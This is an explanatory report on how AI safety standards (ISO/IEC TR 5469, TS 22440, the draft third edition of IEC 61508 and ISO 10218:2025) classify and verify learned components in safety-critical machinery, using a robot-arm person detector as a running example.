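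Finally, the engineers use an AI tool to write the program that compares the detector's output with the protected zone. The finished program stops the arm automatically, so the tool is at level B1. A tool that only suggested hazards for engineers to consider would probably be at B2. Neither tool runs in the factory, but the generated program does, and a mistake in it would be a systematic fault in every copy of the machine.

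If the tool is a large language model, it is probably Class III, and the table lists no adequate method for it. But the program it writes is ordinary software, which engineers can trace, review and test under IEC 61508-3. SC 42 describes a similar route for trained models, in which a person extracts knowledge from the model and writes it into conventional software. It would make sense to judge generated code the same way, but the table has no entry for it.

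### How developers derive acceptance criteria

For a Class II component, developers still have to find the additional methods and decide what result is good enough. TR 5469 approaches this through the "three-stage realization principle", which divides an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For a neural network, inducing knowledge includes training. SC 42 uses the stages, which are not a life cycle, mainly to cover the data, which conventional software standards largely leave out.

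At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break each property into topics, find methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria for the results.

In the car example, one property is specifiability, which is about how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in a picture. For this property, the developers have to decide at the training stage how to label partly hidden objects and how many people should label each picture. In SC 42's example, two people independently mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel and a third person labels a random 10% of the pictures, so that the developers can measure the quality of the labels. An acceptance criterion might be a minimum level of agreement between the labellers, but SC 42 doesn't give a figure.

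For the warehouse robot, SC 42 looks at verifiability at the output stage. Developers define what counts as a correct output and which inputs to test, then measure performance for pixels, pictures, sequences of pictures and the full data set. They also set stopping criteria in advance so that they can't keep testing until the results look good.

The developers then use all the criteria to make an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. They check this argument against principles that do not depend on the technology. One is ALARP, which requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which would require the person detector to protect workers at least as well overall as the scanner it replaces.

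For each machine in Annex B, SC 42 works through only one property at one stage, and gives no numerical thresholds for accepting the system. The list of properties for the warehouse robot includes transparency, but the table that assigns properties to stages has explainability instead. SC 42 carefully distinguishes the two elsewhere.

Annex C is more specific about methods, which it grades by whether an application has low, middle or high requirements. For low requirements, developers make sure they have some data for each major risk factor. For middle requirements, they aim for pairwise coverage, in which every combination of two values appears at least once. If five things about a picture matter, such as lighting, clothing and posture, and each has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 covers every pair. Those 16 may not include a kneeling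 worker in dark clothing under poor light, since that is a combination of three values. For high requirements, developers set a coverage standard to suit the risk, which may include combinations of three. SC 42 does not link these grades to SILs, so a developer working to SIL 2 cannot tell from the annex which methods to use.

### What makes verification difficult

SC 42 lists five problems with verifying and validating learned components. The most basic is the lack of a specification written in advance. The training data and the loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors during training, serve as the specification instead. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as a written requirement. If the formula penalizes a missed person and a false alarm equally, training won't prioritize avoiding the miss, even though only the missed person gets hurt.

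Developers also cannot test the countermeasure for each risk separately. Conventional tests cover too little because a trained model's structure does not follow the structure of the problem. The apparent unpredictability of AI makes testing even harder, particularly when the tests are based on a program's internal structure.

The last problem is drift. TR 5469 describes drift in the inputs and also concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. For instance, the factory might speed up a machine, so that a distance that used to be safe is now too short. The pictures look the same as before, so a monitor that checks only for unusual pictures would not detect the change. Retraining can help with drift, but SC 42 points out that updating safety software is a major undertaking that engineers need to plan for from the start of design.

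In one of the two approaches SC 42 considers, engineers try to understand the trained model itself. If they fully succeeded, they could treat it as Class I. Partial explanations are less useful. A heat map may show which parts of a network contributed to a decision, but unexplained processes in other layers can undermine any conclusion about safety.

SC 42 gives more attention to the other approach, which is to examine how developers built the system. Developers start from the hazard analysis and check that the test data include every dangerous scenario, with enough variety in each. They keep the test data independent of the training data, perhaps by assigning them to separate teams. Where they lack known right answers, they can compare two versions of the system, a method called back-to-back testing. But versions trained on the same data may share the same gaps, and SC 42 warns that comparing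 them will then probably not show whether the tests cover the dangerous scenarios.

Simulation provides known right answers and can safely reproduce situations that would be dangerous in a real factory. Its results are only as accurate as its model of the world, so developers have to validate the simulator too. Physical tests are slower and cover far fewer cases, but they can reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate.

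### Architectures that tolerate mistakes

SC 42 thinks improving the AI is not enough on its own, and prefers a system that stays safe when the AI fails. TR 5469 describes three architectures, which engineers can use separately or together.

The simplest option is a conventional back-up, which can be a basic controller or just a switch that turns off the power. A monitor switches to the back-up when it detects a problem with the learned component.

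This works only if the monitor detects the problem. It can check for inputs unlike the training data, but simple limits on properties such as brightness are unlikely to find all the gaps in a large set of pictures. It can also use the component's confidence, but SC 42 warns that classifiers "often fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence. If the person detector misses a worker behind reflective film and reports an empty floor with high confidence, the monitor may not detect anything unusual. Engineers can use a second learned component as the monitor, but they must show that it is sufficiently independent of the first.

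Another architecture uses a supervision function, which suits the motion planner. A conventional program can set a boundary for the arm and block any command that would move the arm past it.

The limits have to allow for the arm's momentum. An arm moving towards the boundary at speed *v* and slowing at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, this is 0.375 metres, so an arm 0.3 metres inside the boundary can no longer stop in time. The supervision function therefore has to start braking while the remaining distance is at least *v*²/(2*a*). TR 5469 refers to barrier functions, a mathematical method for finding such limits in more complicated systems.

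However, the limits can be so tight that they leave the planner almost no choice. The limiter then largely determines how the arm behaves, and the factory gains little from using AI. Supervision is also of little use for the person detector, which outputs only "person" or "no person". Only "person" is always safe, but a detector that always gave that output would keep the arm permanently stopped. To identify when "no person" was wrong, the supervision function would have to detect people itself.

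The third architecture is redundancy, in which several learned components do the same job and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Suppose three detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, at least two of them would miss the same person only about three times in a million. But if one in ten of each detector's misses came from an image that all three get wrong, the majority vote would miss about one person in 10,000, roughly 30 times the rate for independent mistakes.

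SC 42 suggests making the components more diverse by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It leaves open how to measure diversity and whether measuring it helps in choosing a reliable set of networks. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Simulation can find shared failures, but it can hardly rule them out, because the networks may share a weakness that the simulator does not reproduce. In their presentation of the 2022 draft, Egawa and Mariani suggested redundancy for cases where neither a back-up nor suitable limits exist. The person detector fits that description quite well, so it may have to rely on redundancy, even though it is the component that most needs protection and redundancy is the hardest architecture to justify.

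*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) combines all three architectures in one diagram. The trained AI's outputs pass through voting and then limiting logic, while a supervisory component can switch to a back-up. The paper also proposes making the supervisor a human, to gain trust, and giving the technical monitoring to a separate component.

SC 42 is more cautious about human supervisors because they can introduce new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over. In a robot cell, a person watching a screen is also unlikely to react before an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled a short distance.

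SC 42 adds a statistical approach, which can support any of these architectures. Engineers treat the AI as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and estimate an upper limit for its error rate, with a stated level of confidence. The estimate holds only if the test data sufficiently resemble the inputs in real use. Rare but severe events should appear in the data in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency.

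For a comparable analysis, SC 42 refers to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020). The paper argues that an AI trained on data will have some probability of failure, so engineers should give it part of the system's budget for dangerous failures. For example, SIL 2 allows a function in continuous use fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the cameras, wiring and relays use up 4 × 10⁻⁷, the detector has to stay below 6 × 10⁻⁷. The paper adds that counting classification errors is not enough because some errors matter more than others, and that weighting them may be difficult.

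ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that statistical evidence can help to justify both Class II and Class III components. This seems inconsistent with the table, which gives no adequate method for Class III. The report may mean that statistics contribute to a justification without completing it, but the text does not make this clear.

### Which conventional techniques still apply?

In Annex A of TR 5469, SC 42 reviews how the techniques tabulated in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 apply to AI. It describes most of them as "applicable to AI technology elements as well". This offers limited reassurance because the annex is officially about Class I elements, which existing standards already cover.

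Many of the comments concern trained models, and those comments are more cautious. SC 42 distinguishes elements that are the same in every application, such as mathematical libraries, from those that vary with the application, such as the model. Coding standards suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to models, and code coverage is less informative for a model than for conventional software. Formal proof is possible for parts of a system but hardly possible for the whole system.

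SC 42 illustrates the tracing of safety requirements to software requirements with the example of detecting all pedestrians on a road. It is unclear how to define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair. SC 42 also points to existing standards for safety sensors, which break person detection into measurable functions. For instance, a certain number of pixels might have to return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply this approach with any technology, although it replaces the question "is this a person?" with a simpler one about measurements.

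Some techniques need a new interpretation. Limits on the size of a software module could apply to the number of nodes, connections or layers in a network instead of lines of code. Graceful degradation, in which a system reduces its functions when something goes wrong, could begin when the AI's confidence drops. The robot arm might slow down when the detector's confidence is low, but this would not help when the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

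Earlier assessments differed on boundary value analysis. SC 42 lists it as applicable for tests that run the software, as Salay and colleagues had argued, but gives no reasons.

### Do the classes help anyone decide?

The definitions put a person detector in Class II if adequate methods exist for it and in Class III if they do not. A manufacturer therefore has to determine whether such methods exist before it can classify the detector, and cannot use the class to find out. SC 42 follows the same order in Annex B, first identifying properties and methods and then concluding that the systems are Class II. Two assessors who disagree about whether the methods are good enough will also disagree about the class.

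The usage levels have less of this problem. Engineers can usually work out from a machine's design whether a component is part of a safety function, although levels C and D are sometimes hard to tell apart. The classes still help organise the work, because developers have to go through a system element by element and state which methods they rely on for each. But the classes do not provide an independent test of whether those methods are adequate.

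One defence of SC 42 is that a Technical Report may only inform. It could not have required a minimum detection rate or prescribed how an assessor should choose between Class II and Class III. Flehmig and colleagues complain that the report leaves "gaps without recommendations", but ISO and IEC's rules do not allow recommendations in this type of document. (SC 42 came close to making one anyway, when it wrote that the use of certain simulation methods "is encouraged".)

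This defence accounts for the report's lack of binding thresholds, but not for its lack of a complete example. The rules would have allowed SC 42 to describe a real detector, with its measured error rates and an assessor's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, because an example imposes no requirements. Readers could then have seen where one assessor set the boundary between the classes.

The document's informative status may also matter less outside the committees. Ladkin writes that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as guidance on the state of professional practice, whether they are normative or informative. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to "require" Technical Reports in practice. If so, a manufacturer may have to defend its choice of class to an assessor or a judge, using definitions that national bodies approved only as information.

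## How are the report's classes becoming requirements?

Two projects are turning the scheme in TR 5469 into requirements that manufacturers can conform to. One is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a Technical Specification that will succeed the report. The other is the third edition of IEC 61508, whose scope uses the AI technology classes under the name "software technology classes". IEC's 2025 draft of that edition relies on TS 22440 for the requirements on Class II software.

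### The three parts of TS 22440

Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. All three cover the same subjects:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm (usage levels A1 and A2)
- conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, such as a laser scanner guarding an arm whose path a learned planner chooses (the planner is at level C or D)
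- AI tools that help to design, develop or verify safety functions (levels B1 and B2).

DIN describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a set of requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use with the applicable functional safety standards. The maker of a person detector will therefore need both TS 22440 and a standard such as IEC 61508.

SC 42 is drafting TS 22440 with SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, in a joint working group called JWG 4. *New Work Item Proposal*, a page from BSI, the British standards body, presents the group as a way to combine traditional functional safety methods with knowledge of AI. National bodies don't all assign the work to the same kind of committee, so a country's comments may lean towards AI or towards functional safety. BSI gave the proposal for Part 2 to its AI committee, while DIN gave Part 1 to the German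 committee on functional safety.

ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project on 6 May 2024. Part 3 has reached the committee draft stage, and comments on it closed on 10 April 2026 in IEC and a day later in SC 42. Its technical content can still change a good deal. Public catalogues give the scopes of the three parts but none of the requirements.

BSI states a fairly modest purpose for the series, calling it a "comprehensive guide" that will explain the risks of AI, the difficulty of verifying its decisions and some possible solutions. BSI does not mention error rates, pass marks or SILs. Part 3 could still supply the complete worked example that TR 5469 lacks.

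### What changes when guidance becomes "shall"

TR 5469's sentence about inspecting AI components for data drift is not binding. But if Part 1 of TS 22440 states that developers *shall* inspect for drift, a developer who skips the inspection cannot claim conformity, and an assessor has grounds to refuse a certificate.

JWG 4 would have to change more than the verb, because ISO/IEC want every requirement to be objectively verifiable and two assessors could easily disagree about whether an inspection was thorough. It would need something closer to "the developer shall list the sources of drift and state how the system detects each one". An assessor can check that the list exists and that each entry has a detection method, but would still have to judge whether the list is complete.

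TR 5469's table of levels and classes is harder to convert into requirements. For Class II components, it calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", and "appropriate" is about as subjective as the phrases that ISO/IEC forbid. But the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 requires "appropriate" techniques, so there is a precedent for keeping the word. If JWG 4 keeps it, developers will be required to choose methods but won't get much more help in choosing them.

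The split into parts also affects what developers must do. If Part 1 requires them to set a maximum rate of missed persons, and Part 2 only advises them on how to choose it, a developer could ignore the advice, set a lax limit and still conform.

Once conformity depends on the class, a Class III rating could keep a detector out of any factory that demands a certificate. Developers will therefore have a strong reason to argue for Class II.

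Myklebust and colleagues expect the requirements to eventually carry legal weight. They describe a path from TR 5469 through TS 22440 to a European standard with an "Annex ZZ", which links the standard to EU legislation. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, manufacturers can use it to show that they comply with the law. A vague sentence in TS 22440 could end up in that standard.

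### How the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes

IEC took up AI late in this revision of IEC 61508. In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission that deals with workplace safety in standards, criticised the standard for having no usable information on AI. The revision then under way made no provision for it either. By February 2025, when the drafts went out for the enquiry vote, IEC had added definitions of the software technology classes to Part 4, the vocabulary for the whole series.

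Parts 1 and 3 then use the classes to say what the standard applies to, but they do not agree.

| Class | Part 1 (general requirements), scope item o | Part 3 (software), scope item k |
|---|---|---|
| I | Applies | Applies |
| II | Applies, with the additional requirements in TS 22440 | Applies |
| III | No entry, apart from a note on hardware | Applies |

In Part 3, IEC begins item k with "Does apply to software algorithms" and lists two entries under it, one for Class I and one for Classes II and III together. Only notes follow. In one, IEC explains that the classes relate to the general term "artificial intelligence". In another, it refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 "for further details", but this reference sets no condition. Taken literally, item k therefore admits all three classes on the same terms.

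Separating Class I from the other two serves no purpose if the standard treats them all alike, so the drafters may have meant to attach a condition to the second entry, or even to exclude it. This is a guess from the layout, but the draft of Part 1 gives it some support. In that draft, IEC applies the standard to Class II only "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". Class III appears only in a note, which allows developers to apply the concept of SILs to the hardware that runs such software.

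Part 1 doesn't expressly exclude Class III. Elsewhere in the same list, IEC writes "does not cover" when it wants to keep something out, as with electric shock from the equipment itself. But a developer can use Part 3 only in conjunction with Part 1, so the most sensible reading of the two together is:

- Class I software follows IEC 61508 as it stands.
- Class II software also needs TS 22440.
- Class III software has no defined route to conformity, even though Part 3 lists it as within scope.

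A developer who reads Part 3 literally might run a Class III model on well-written code, follow the coding and configuration rules, and claim conformity on the grounds that item k covers the model. An assessor could object that the conformance clause in Part 1 requires developers to show that they have met the objectives of every clause as well as the relevant requirements. Clear wording in the scope would have prevented this dispute.

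It is also unclear whether TS 22440 is compulsory. IEC refers to its "additional requirements" in the scope of Part 1, but to "external guidance" in the forewords. TS 22440 is not among Part 1's normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of the standard's own requirements. A developer could cite this omission to argue that TS 22440 is optional, even if an assessor reads the scope as making it compulsory. IEC (2025) lists no AI document among the normative references for Part 2, which covers hardware.

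Part 1 places the definitions of the classes at 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 in Part 4, but Part 3 places them at 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 1's numbers seem to be one too high, because 3.2.17 in Part 4 is "direct verification", a term for checking the output of a software tool.

Annex J of Part 3 covers "data driven systems", but it is less relevant to learned components than that phrase suggests. Its headings concern configurable parameters and the role of tools, and the annex is informative, so it sets no requirements.

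### The 2010 rows and the final vote

The 2010 edition advised against AI for fault correction and against dynamic reconfiguration. In the foreword to the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC limits all requirements on the use of AI to the references in the scope. If that is accurate, the AI row can't keep its "not recommended" grade, and IEC has probably deleted the row. The foreword has no comparable statement about dynamic reconfiguration, so that row may have survived. Anyone with the published standard will be able to check quickly, because IEC keeps the old reference numbers in its tables and writes "Not Used" where it has removed a technique.

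Deleting the AI row would change little for a person detector, which the row never really covered. The deletion would matter more as a signal, because developers and assessors have often read the row as advice against AI in general.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on the final drafts of Part 1 and Part 3 closed on 13 November. The project records don't include the result, and the stage they list, 50.60, marks the end of voting, not approval. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The same page dates the enquiry draft to early 2026, a year after IEC circulated it, so the forecast may rest on an old timetable. Early 2027 is still plausible because the final vote ended in November.

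IEC's summary of the final Part 1 still mentions the software technology classes and external guidance. Its summary of the final Part 3 doesn't mention AI, although the 2025 foreword put AI first among the technical changes. IEC may have corrected or removed item k in between, or it may have shortened the summary.

The technical content of a final draft cannot change after the vote, so any contradiction left in it will appear in the published standard. IEC also sets a "stability date" for each standard, and the committee intends to leave the content unchanged until then. The 2025 drafts proposed a date of 2028.

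### Write the requirements in, or refer to them?

SC 65A chose to classify learned components in IEC 61508 and leave the requirements for them to another document.

The wide reach of IEC 61508 is a good reason to include the AI requirements in it. It is a basic safety publication, a standard that other committees use when they write their own. The cover of the 2025 draft lists 21 IEC committees interested in the text, including those for railways, machinery and medical equipment. According to IEC, the standard's requirements apply in another committee's publications only if that committee refers to or includes them. A committee that already builds on IEC 61508 would find the AI requirements in the text it is used to adopting. If IEC 61508 only refers to TS 22440, the committee has to decide separately whether to adopt that document, and some committees may not make that decision.

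The voting rules provide another reason. An International Standard fails if more than one-quarter of the votes are negative. That limit does not apply to a Technical Specification, which can therefore pass against opposition that would defeat a standard. SC 65A could refer to TS 22440 to bring requirements into an International Standard, even if those requirements might have failed as part of the standard itself. National bodies voted on the reference, but not on the finished requirements.

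On the other side, methods for verifying neural networks are changing quickly, and IEC has taken more than 16 years to replace the 2010 edition. A table of recommended techniques for neural networks written in 2025 could be badly out of date by the time of a fourth edition. ISO/IEC can revise TS 22440 without reopening the seven parts of IEC 61508. The joint group also has AI experts, whom a committee on industrial control systems may lack. Technical Specifications are also meant for subjects that are still developing, as this one is.

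Myklebust and colleagues also ask how to divide the coverage of AI between IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industry. A refinery that adds a learned component to its shutdown system would look first at IEC 61511. If every sector committee writes its own AI clauses, the same component could have to meet different requirements in a refinery and a car factory. A shared document such as TS 22440 could prevent that, whichever standard refers to it.

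The main risk is that TS 22440 isn't finished. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 only nine months before IEC referred to it in the 2025 draft. If IEC publishes first, the developer of a Class II component will have a standard that applies only in combination with requirements that haven't been published. The developer could wait, negotiate with an assessor on the basis of TR 5469, or work from a draft that may change. IEC does not say which of these would be acceptable.

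A further risk is that the reference is undated. Under IEC's rules, the latest edition of an undated reference applies. This keeps the standard current, but a revision of TS 22440 could change the requirements for a detector without any change to IEC 61508.

Referring to TS 22440 was probably the better choice, mainly because SC 65A had no settled methods to write down. Otherwise, it would have had to delay the whole revision or include clauses as vague as "appropriate set of requirements". But the drafts handle the reference poorly. SC 65A could have stated whether TS 22440 is binding, what developers should use until it comes out, and whether Class III software can conform at all.

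### One person detector under both documents

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the camera system from the earlier examples for a protective stop at SIL 2. The system is at usage level A1, and an assessor accepts that it belongs in Class II. The manufacturer works from the 2025 wording of IEC 61508.

The work starts with the hazard analysis, which must include malevolent and unauthorised actions. For this system, the manufacturer might consider a worker who tapes over a camera to avoid stoppages, or a contractor who tampers with the labels on the training pictures.

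Next, the manufacturer has to specify the safety function and its systematic capability, which is IEC's term for the confidence that a system meets its safety requirements despite possible systematic faults. The third edition separates systematic capability more clearly from the SIL that the function needs. IEC still expects traceability, which it has moved into a new table covering the whole software life cycle, but tracing the function to the detector's weights is as hard as before.

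The hardware is more straightforward. If the camera and processor together have a dangerous failure every five million hours on average, their rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well below the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. But suppose the detector misses one kneeling worker in 1,000, and somebody kneels in the arm's path once every 100 hours. That gives

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour,

which is ten times the limit even if the hardware never fails. IEC's drafts do not settle whether these misses count. Braband and Schäbe would include them in the budget for dangerous failures. They are also systematic failures, though, and IEC keeps its old rule that developers who meet all the requirements can claim the target rate without measuring such failures. Under that rule, the manufacturer might be able to claim SIL 2 for this detector. Whether it can will depend on how strict the requirements in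 TS 22440 turn out to be.

The claim would have to cover the whole stopping function, from the cameras to the motor, because IEC does not give a final SIL to only part of a safety function. A supplier who sells only the detector can provide evidence for the claim but cannot sell a "SIL 2 detector" in the full sense.

The third edition also has a normative annex with new minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment, so the engineers who trained the detector may not be able to approve it themselves. Another normative annex covers software tools used during development. The training program is arguably one of these, because a fault in it could damage the weights without leaving any trace in the code that runs in the factory.

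For the training itself, the manufacturer needs TS 22440. Myklebust and colleagues list the phases that existing functional safety standards leave out, and these are a reasonable guess at what Part 1 will have to cover. They include analysing the risks that the AI introduces, preparing data, training the model, testing it, monitoring its inputs and outputs in use, and deciding when to retrain it. If JWG 4 writes a requirement for each phase, the manufacturer will have to keep records of every phase.

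IEC suggests that one way to bring the evidence together is a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets the requirements. Myklebust and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI and compare them to arguing in court. Their list of new topics for an AI safety case includes "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. For example, the manufacturer might argue that the detector finds kneeling workers because it found nearly all of them in 3,000 test pictures. A defeater would be that the pictures were all taken in daylight and the factory runs a night shift.

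Updates bring another problem. IEC has added requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change to check that everything still works. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector and repeats a test with 50,000 pictures. The new version finds 200 people that the old one missed, but misses 30 that the old one found. In conventional software, a newly failing test usually means that the programmer has broken something and should fix it. Retraining often causes a few new mistakes, and fixing those 30 may create others. The manufacturer could argue that the new version is safer overall, but if the 30 are all kneeling workers in the arm's path, it may be more dangerous. The public texts of IEC 61508 and TS 22440 don't give the manufacturer a rule for deciding whether to install the new version.

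## What does the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 ask of robots that learn?

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, such as the arm that carries car doors. Its 2025 revision lets a manufacturer build a robot that learns its movements without meeting any special requirement, as long as the safety functions that protect people reach a stated performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL). The revision does not sort AI software into classes, whereas IEC's drafts of IEC 61508 do. Relying on these safety functions works well for a fixed arm with a conventional sensor, but it works less well when the sensor is also learned, and it fails for a robot that falls over when somebody cuts the power.

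### The robot and the cell

The standard has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone, which counts as partly completed machinery because an arm can't do any work until it has a gripper and a task. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation and is mainly for integrators, the companies that build the installation around an arm.

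Part 2 separates the robot application from the robot cell. The application consists of the arm, gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. The cell is the application plus whatever protects people from it. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide that protection instead of a fence (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*). Roberta Nelson Shea led the working group that revised both parts, and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots.

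In the car door example, Part 1 covers the arm's brakes and speed monitoring, while Part 2 covers the scanner, the size of the protected zone and the grip on the door. A learned motion planner replaces the task program, which is part of the application. Retraining the planner therefore arguably changes the application, and the integrator would have to check whether the original validation still holds.

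### What changed from 2011

Most of the changes state requirements that careful readers had already inferred from the 2011 edition. For example, ISO now explicitly requires sufficient mechanical strength, although Nelson Shea knows of no manufacturer that built robots without it. The bigger change is in the number of required safety functions, which Nelson Shea says rose from only a few in the old Part 1 to more than 20 in the new one.

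Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, listed the level for each function in the draft at that time. These are some of them:

| Safety function | What it does | PL in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the arm when a safeguard detects a person | d |
| Monitored speed | Checks that the arm stays below a set speed | d |
| Software-based limiting | Keeps the arm inside a set space | d |
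| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps enough distance between the arm and people | d |
| Power and force limiting | Limits how hard the arm can hit or press | d |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when somebody presses the red button | c |
| Normal stop | Ends ordinary operation | a |

For PL d, the draft let manufacturers either use a "Category 3" architecture, in which no single fault disables the function, or show fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That limit is about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. An integrator working to Part 2 could use a comprehensive risk assessment to justify a lower level, but a manufacturer working to Part 1 could not.

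ISO also introduced two classes of robot, unrelated to the AI technology classes in TR 5469. In the 2022 draft, a Class I robot weighs less than 10 kg and cannot exceed a force of 50 newtons or a speed of 250 millimetres per second, even with all its limiting functions switched off. Every other robot is Class II. Class I robots have much lighter requirements for safety functions, and they are the easiest case for learned motion because their motors are too weak to do much harm whatever the planner commands. The integrator still has to consider what the robot is holding, since a blade pushed with 50 newtons of force is dangerous.

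The cybersecurity requirements are short. Both parts of the draft required a cybersecurity assessment, and Part 2 added that if a threat could create a safety risk, the integrator must prevent unauthorised access to the control system. Restricting access would help against an intruder who replaces the planner's weights on the factory floor, but not against someone who tampered with the training data at the supplier months earlier.

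Finally, ISO absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 Technical Specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a foam block in its gripper may not be harmless with a screwdriver. The standard covers three techniques for such applications:

- hand-guided control, where a person leads the arm by hand
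- speed and separation monitoring, where the arm slows or stops before anyone can reach it
- power and force limiting, where contact may happen but must stay below limits for pain or injury.

### Does the standard mention machine learning?

Neither part has a clause or annex on AI or machine learning. The introductions don't mention them, and the forewords don't list them among the main changes since 2011. Part 2 lists about 40 standards as normative references, but not TR 5469 or TS 22440. A note in the body of the standard might still mention AI.

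The working group's leader has not presented AI as a topic of the revision either. Her 2022 goals included "technology advancements", but the slides that follow are about brakes, stop functions and control stations. AI doesn't come up in *ISO10218 Update Roberta Nelson Shea full interview*, published by the US automation trade association A3, where she calls progress in safety technology evolutionary and gives radio-based and 3D sensors as examples.

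An arm with a learned planner still fits ISO's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" programmable in three or more axes, so this silence does not amount to a ban. It is not an endorsement of AI in safety functions either. A manufacturer who wants a learned component to carry out the protective stop has to reach the required PL or SIL through ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, the machinery standards that Part 2 cites. The manufacturer then faces the same difficulties with specifications and traceability that developers have under IEC 61508.

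The third edition of IEC 61508 will not automatically change this. Part 2 cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2, the hardware part, and ISO states that when a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies. The new software classes could start to apply to robot makers through a later revision of ISO 10218 or of the machinery standards, or because an assessor asks for them.

In the IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, a member of a robotics committee at the British engineering institution argues that the AI standards extend ISO 10218-1. In this view, ISO 10218-1 relies on predictable behaviour, and standards such as TS 22440 deal with the extra uncertainty that learned components bring. This is a reasonable way to fit the documents together, but the arm's path doesn't have to be predictable if the scanner reliably stops the arm in time.

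Rules written without AI in mind can still affect how developers work with it. According to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, the revision no longer permits manual high-speed operation with some protective devices switched off, which earlier editions allowed so that people could observe the process. Engineers who want to stand beside the arm and watch a newly trained planner run at full speed now have to keep the protective devices on or watch from outside the protected zone.

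American companies are in much the same position. The previous US standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012, contained both parts of the 2011 edition. *What's New in the ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (Schirn, 2025) describes its successor, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, as harmonized with both new parts. The new standard therefore mainly adds the ISO revision's changes to American practice, including the longer list of safety functions and the rules for collaborative applications. A national adoption can go further than ISO, as Canada's version of the 2011 edition did by adding requirements for companies that use robots.

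### How far away must a person be?

Speed and separation monitoring shows why ISO could leave learned motion alone. The idea is that a person walking towards a moving arm should never be able to reach it before it stops. Part 2 has a normative annex on the separation distance. The formula in ISO/TS 15066, from which ISO took most of these requirements, is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

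Some of the symbols are simplified here. *S* is the protective distance. The person moves at speed *v*ₕ and the robot at *v*ᵣ. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person crosses the limit until the brakes act, and *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* allows for how far somebody can reach past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor responds, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

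Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when nothing measures the person's speed. The arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. The scanner's beam is parallel to the floor and 0.2 metres above it. For such a beam, ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, sets *C* at 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the beam's height, with a minimum of 0.85 metres. The last two values in the table are assumptions.

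| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Arm's movement before the brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Reach past the beam | 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Error in the worker's position | assumed | 0.10 |
| Error in the arm's position | assumed | 0.03 |
| **Protective distance** | | **2.35** |

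The arm has to stop if the worker comes closer than 2.35 metres. None of the terms used to calculate this distance depends on how the arm chose its path. The distance is the same whether an engineer programmed the path point by point or a neural network learned it from a million simulated attempts. It also stays the same if the planner chooses different paths for the same input or keeps learning every night.

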